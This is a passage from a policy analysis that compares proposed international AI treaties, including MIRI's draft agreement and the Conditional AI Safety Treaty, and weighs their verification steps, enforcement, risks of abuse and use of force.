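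1. An employee contacts the technical body, or Chinese intelligence notices the site. The draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum.
2. China raises its concern with the United States, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, China asks for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the United States has 24 hours to let inspectors in.
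4. The Council rules that there was a breach. It can require the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". American authorities punish the company under American law.
5. If the United States protects the company instead, other members can move from trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans to cyberattacks, seizure of chips and finally military strikes.

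Even if the Council approves the inspection immediately, the five days and the 24 hours add up to six days, so the run could be over before inspectors arrive. They might still find the model, unless the company had copied it elsewhere. In a registered data centre the response could be much quicker, because monitors would already be on site.

The third step is the most likely to fail. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own companies. A French or South Korean company would have no such protection. To address this, the draft would also have each of the two powers run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the technical body knows. China might learn this way what the American company was doing, but inspectors would still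 have no access to the company's facilities.

A fairly simple remedy would be to let challenge inspections go ahead without the Council's approval. The draft's existing limit of 20 a year in each country would then become a quota like those in the American and Soviet missile treaties, and neither side could block a visit.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues would let government AI safety institutes choose the treaty's compute threshold. Other proposals they review start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, so this choice would largely determine how many companies the treaty covered. The treaty would apply to both military and civilian models and would need both the United States and China as members.

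Under the treaty, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management, since such audits are routine in other dangerous industries and reveal fewer secrets. The institutes could also demand a safety case, in which the developer sets out the hazards and the evidence that it has kept the risks below a given level. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect the risk of serious damage to a reactor's core to be less than one in 10,000 a year, but nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

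If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, member states would have to make sure that its development paused. The proposal is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden on the developer, but the duty to pause begins only when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on them. For many models, the institutes could reach neither conclusion, because tests cannot certify that a model is safe. A treaty would have to settle whether training of those models could continue.

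If a company secretly trained above the threshold on rented chips, the cloud provider would have to report how much computing the company used. If the company owned the chips, the first sign would have to come from sales records, electricity use or an inspection. The national institute would then demand an audit, and the government would order a pause if the institute found the risk unacceptable. A company that refused would face whatever penalties national law provided. The proposal contains no sanctions for a government that does nothing.

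The proposal is most likely to fail at the finding of unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. An American institute would therefore judge American models, under a government that wants American companies to stay ahead, and the evidence would often be ambiguous enough to justify waiting. Other members' institutes would have to accept its results or start a dispute, and the proposal has no procedure for resolving one.

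The next step, in which the host state stops the developer, is less of a problem, at least technically. The American export-control order against Anthropic kept its frontier models offline for nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The difficulty for a treaty is making a host state willing to act on another country's concerns.

### Restraint as self-interest

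Martin and Kelly's argument would remove much of that difficulty if both governments believed it. Some invented numbers show what it depends on. Suppose that a government values a halt by both countries at 50 points, winning a race at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If its rival has stopped and racing alone has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, racing is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 points,

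so restraint is much better. If the chance is only 1%, racing is worth 89 points and the government should race. With these values the balance tips at about 4.5%. Many disagreements about AI treaties are really disagreements about this probability.

The calculation also assumes that the rival has stopped. If the rival is racing anyway, the danger exists whatever the government does, and the government may prefer to race rather than fall behind. Holding back is therefore rational only if the government can see that its rival is holding back too. To address this problem, Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) proposes constraints that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

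A company that started a banned run under such a system would be unlikely to report it. The first signal would probably come from an auditor or the rival state, and the company's own government would then have to stop the run and punish the company. The audit is the most vulnerable step. An auditor the company can send away, as Anthropic and OpenAI still can, is unlikely to discover a project the company wants to hide. Auditors would need a legal right to see records of all the company's computing, including unreported work.

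### American and Chinese advantage

Any of the three proposals needs American consent, and the White House opposes global governance of AI. MIRI replies that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should make them act. The Council's design would make American consent a little easier to win, because the United States could veto any decision it disliked. But the draft concedes that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI.

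In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI arms control would mainly benefit China. They say China is behind in models and chips and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. They also reject the comparison with weapons, which inspectors can count and treaties can cap, because they see AI as a general-purpose technology whose industrial inputs countries compete over.

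The first argument is strong only if China can cheat, because a verified halt would stop China from catching up by training larger models. The second supports the MIRI draft in one respect, since chips are the most important industrial input and inspectors can count them. It is a better argument against the research ban, because inspectors have no similar way to track ideas.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *AI Dialogue with China* that a state can leave a treaty and build what it likes, or stay in and cheat. Its example of leaving is Japan, which announced in 1934 that it would withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. MIRI's draft cites the same treaty as a success because it made navies scrap dozens of large warships. The treaty limited the great powers' battleships for more than a decade, then failed when one of them no longer wanted it. Ten years of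 limits on AI development would be valuable for safety research, but a country that left an AI treaty could catch up much faster than one that had to build battleships.

Better monitoring will not entirely prevent cheating. An article in War on the Rocks considers an agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance, and finds that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Each additional check may reveal strategic secrets, but limiting what inspectors see leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more checks. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, acknowledges in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI work. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. As AI does more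 of the research, such refusals could matter as much as human whistleblowers, though a government set on cheating would try to train its systems not to refuse.

### The danger of abuse

A body that tracks chips, reads training data and questions scientists could also help a government control its critics. MIRI's draft acknowledges that some of its measures could help authoritarians, but argues that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would put perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. It recommends narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

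The reply is persuasive only to people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone else would be weighing a speculative danger against surveillance that would start within months. The two vetoes protect the United States and China from each other, but a researcher in Kenya could not appeal a ban on her work to any international court. An independent appeals panel would be easy to add, and so would a rule that the research restrictions expire unless the members renew them.

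The Conditional AI Safety Treaty creates less of this risk because national institutes would hold most of the power and national courts could review their actions. For the same reason, it would do less to constrain a government that protected its own developers.

### Lost research

A research ban would deprive doctors and engineers, as well as AI companies, of better training methods. MIRI's team calls such bans "normally a bad idea" but gives three reasons for an exception. First, steady progress in these methods would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. Second, a single invention can bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to a 2024 estimate cited in the draft. Third, an approach to AI that needed few chips would escape the compute limits.

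The draft allows research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a cheaper way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one. American courts might also object to a ban on publishing. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban violates free speech.

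Some critics would prefer a short pause, during which AI systems would do the safety research. MIRI doubts this would work, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may be unsafe to rely on. The length matters because a halt of two years would be far easier to accept than one of several decades. A treaty could start with a short halt and require a vote to extend it, though under the draft's rules either power could then end the halt by voting no.

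### Force and the risk of war

The MIRI draft lets any member use force as a last resort if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence against the rules. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians, and take no territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but either of its members can block a finding against itself.

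MIRI defends this by arguing that states already attack programmes they consider dangerous, and that clear rules would deter violations and restrain such attacks. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. The air strikes are now a poor example, because inspectors have since lost track of Iran's most dangerous uranium.

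The legal basis for strikes is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend this right to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is hard to fit into either category. Members could agree in advance to tolerate strikes on one another, but a state that never joined would not have consented, and its allies would be free to respond.

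Innocent sites are also likely to be targeted by mistake. Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 suspicious sites, five of which hide a banned project. If they correctly identify all five but wrongly accuse 1% of the others, they will have about 15 targets, about ten of them innocent. Inspections could identify the innocent sites before anyone attacked, but a state outside the treaty has no duty to admit inspectors.

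The threat of force is barely credible against a nuclear power. China would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas over a training run, and the United States would have the same reason to hesitate over one in China. Force could deter smaller states, but the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers, would have to rely on sanctions and on each other's fear of a race. Leaving military force out of a treaty would therefore weaken it little between those two countries and make it much easier for other governments to sign.

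### Support and refusal in 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly backed any of the three proposals, and no leading developer appears to have either. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The leaders behind the Call for Control of September 2026 asked for a new institution but not a halt. The closest thing to support from a developer is a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for agreed limits on training.

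The American government is instead building a secret national system. According to Tech Policy Press, a group led by the National Security Agency worked during the summer on a framework that gives the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will not publish the framework. Secret tests might still catch a dangerous model, but they would give China no evidence that American developers were keeping a promise.

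MIRI's team doesn't expect governments to adopt its agreement soon and proposes reaching it in stages. The early steps include research on verification, shared information about large data centres, and hotlines between American and Chinese officials, much like the incident channel agreed in September. R Street also favours talks with China but would not seek a formal agreement.
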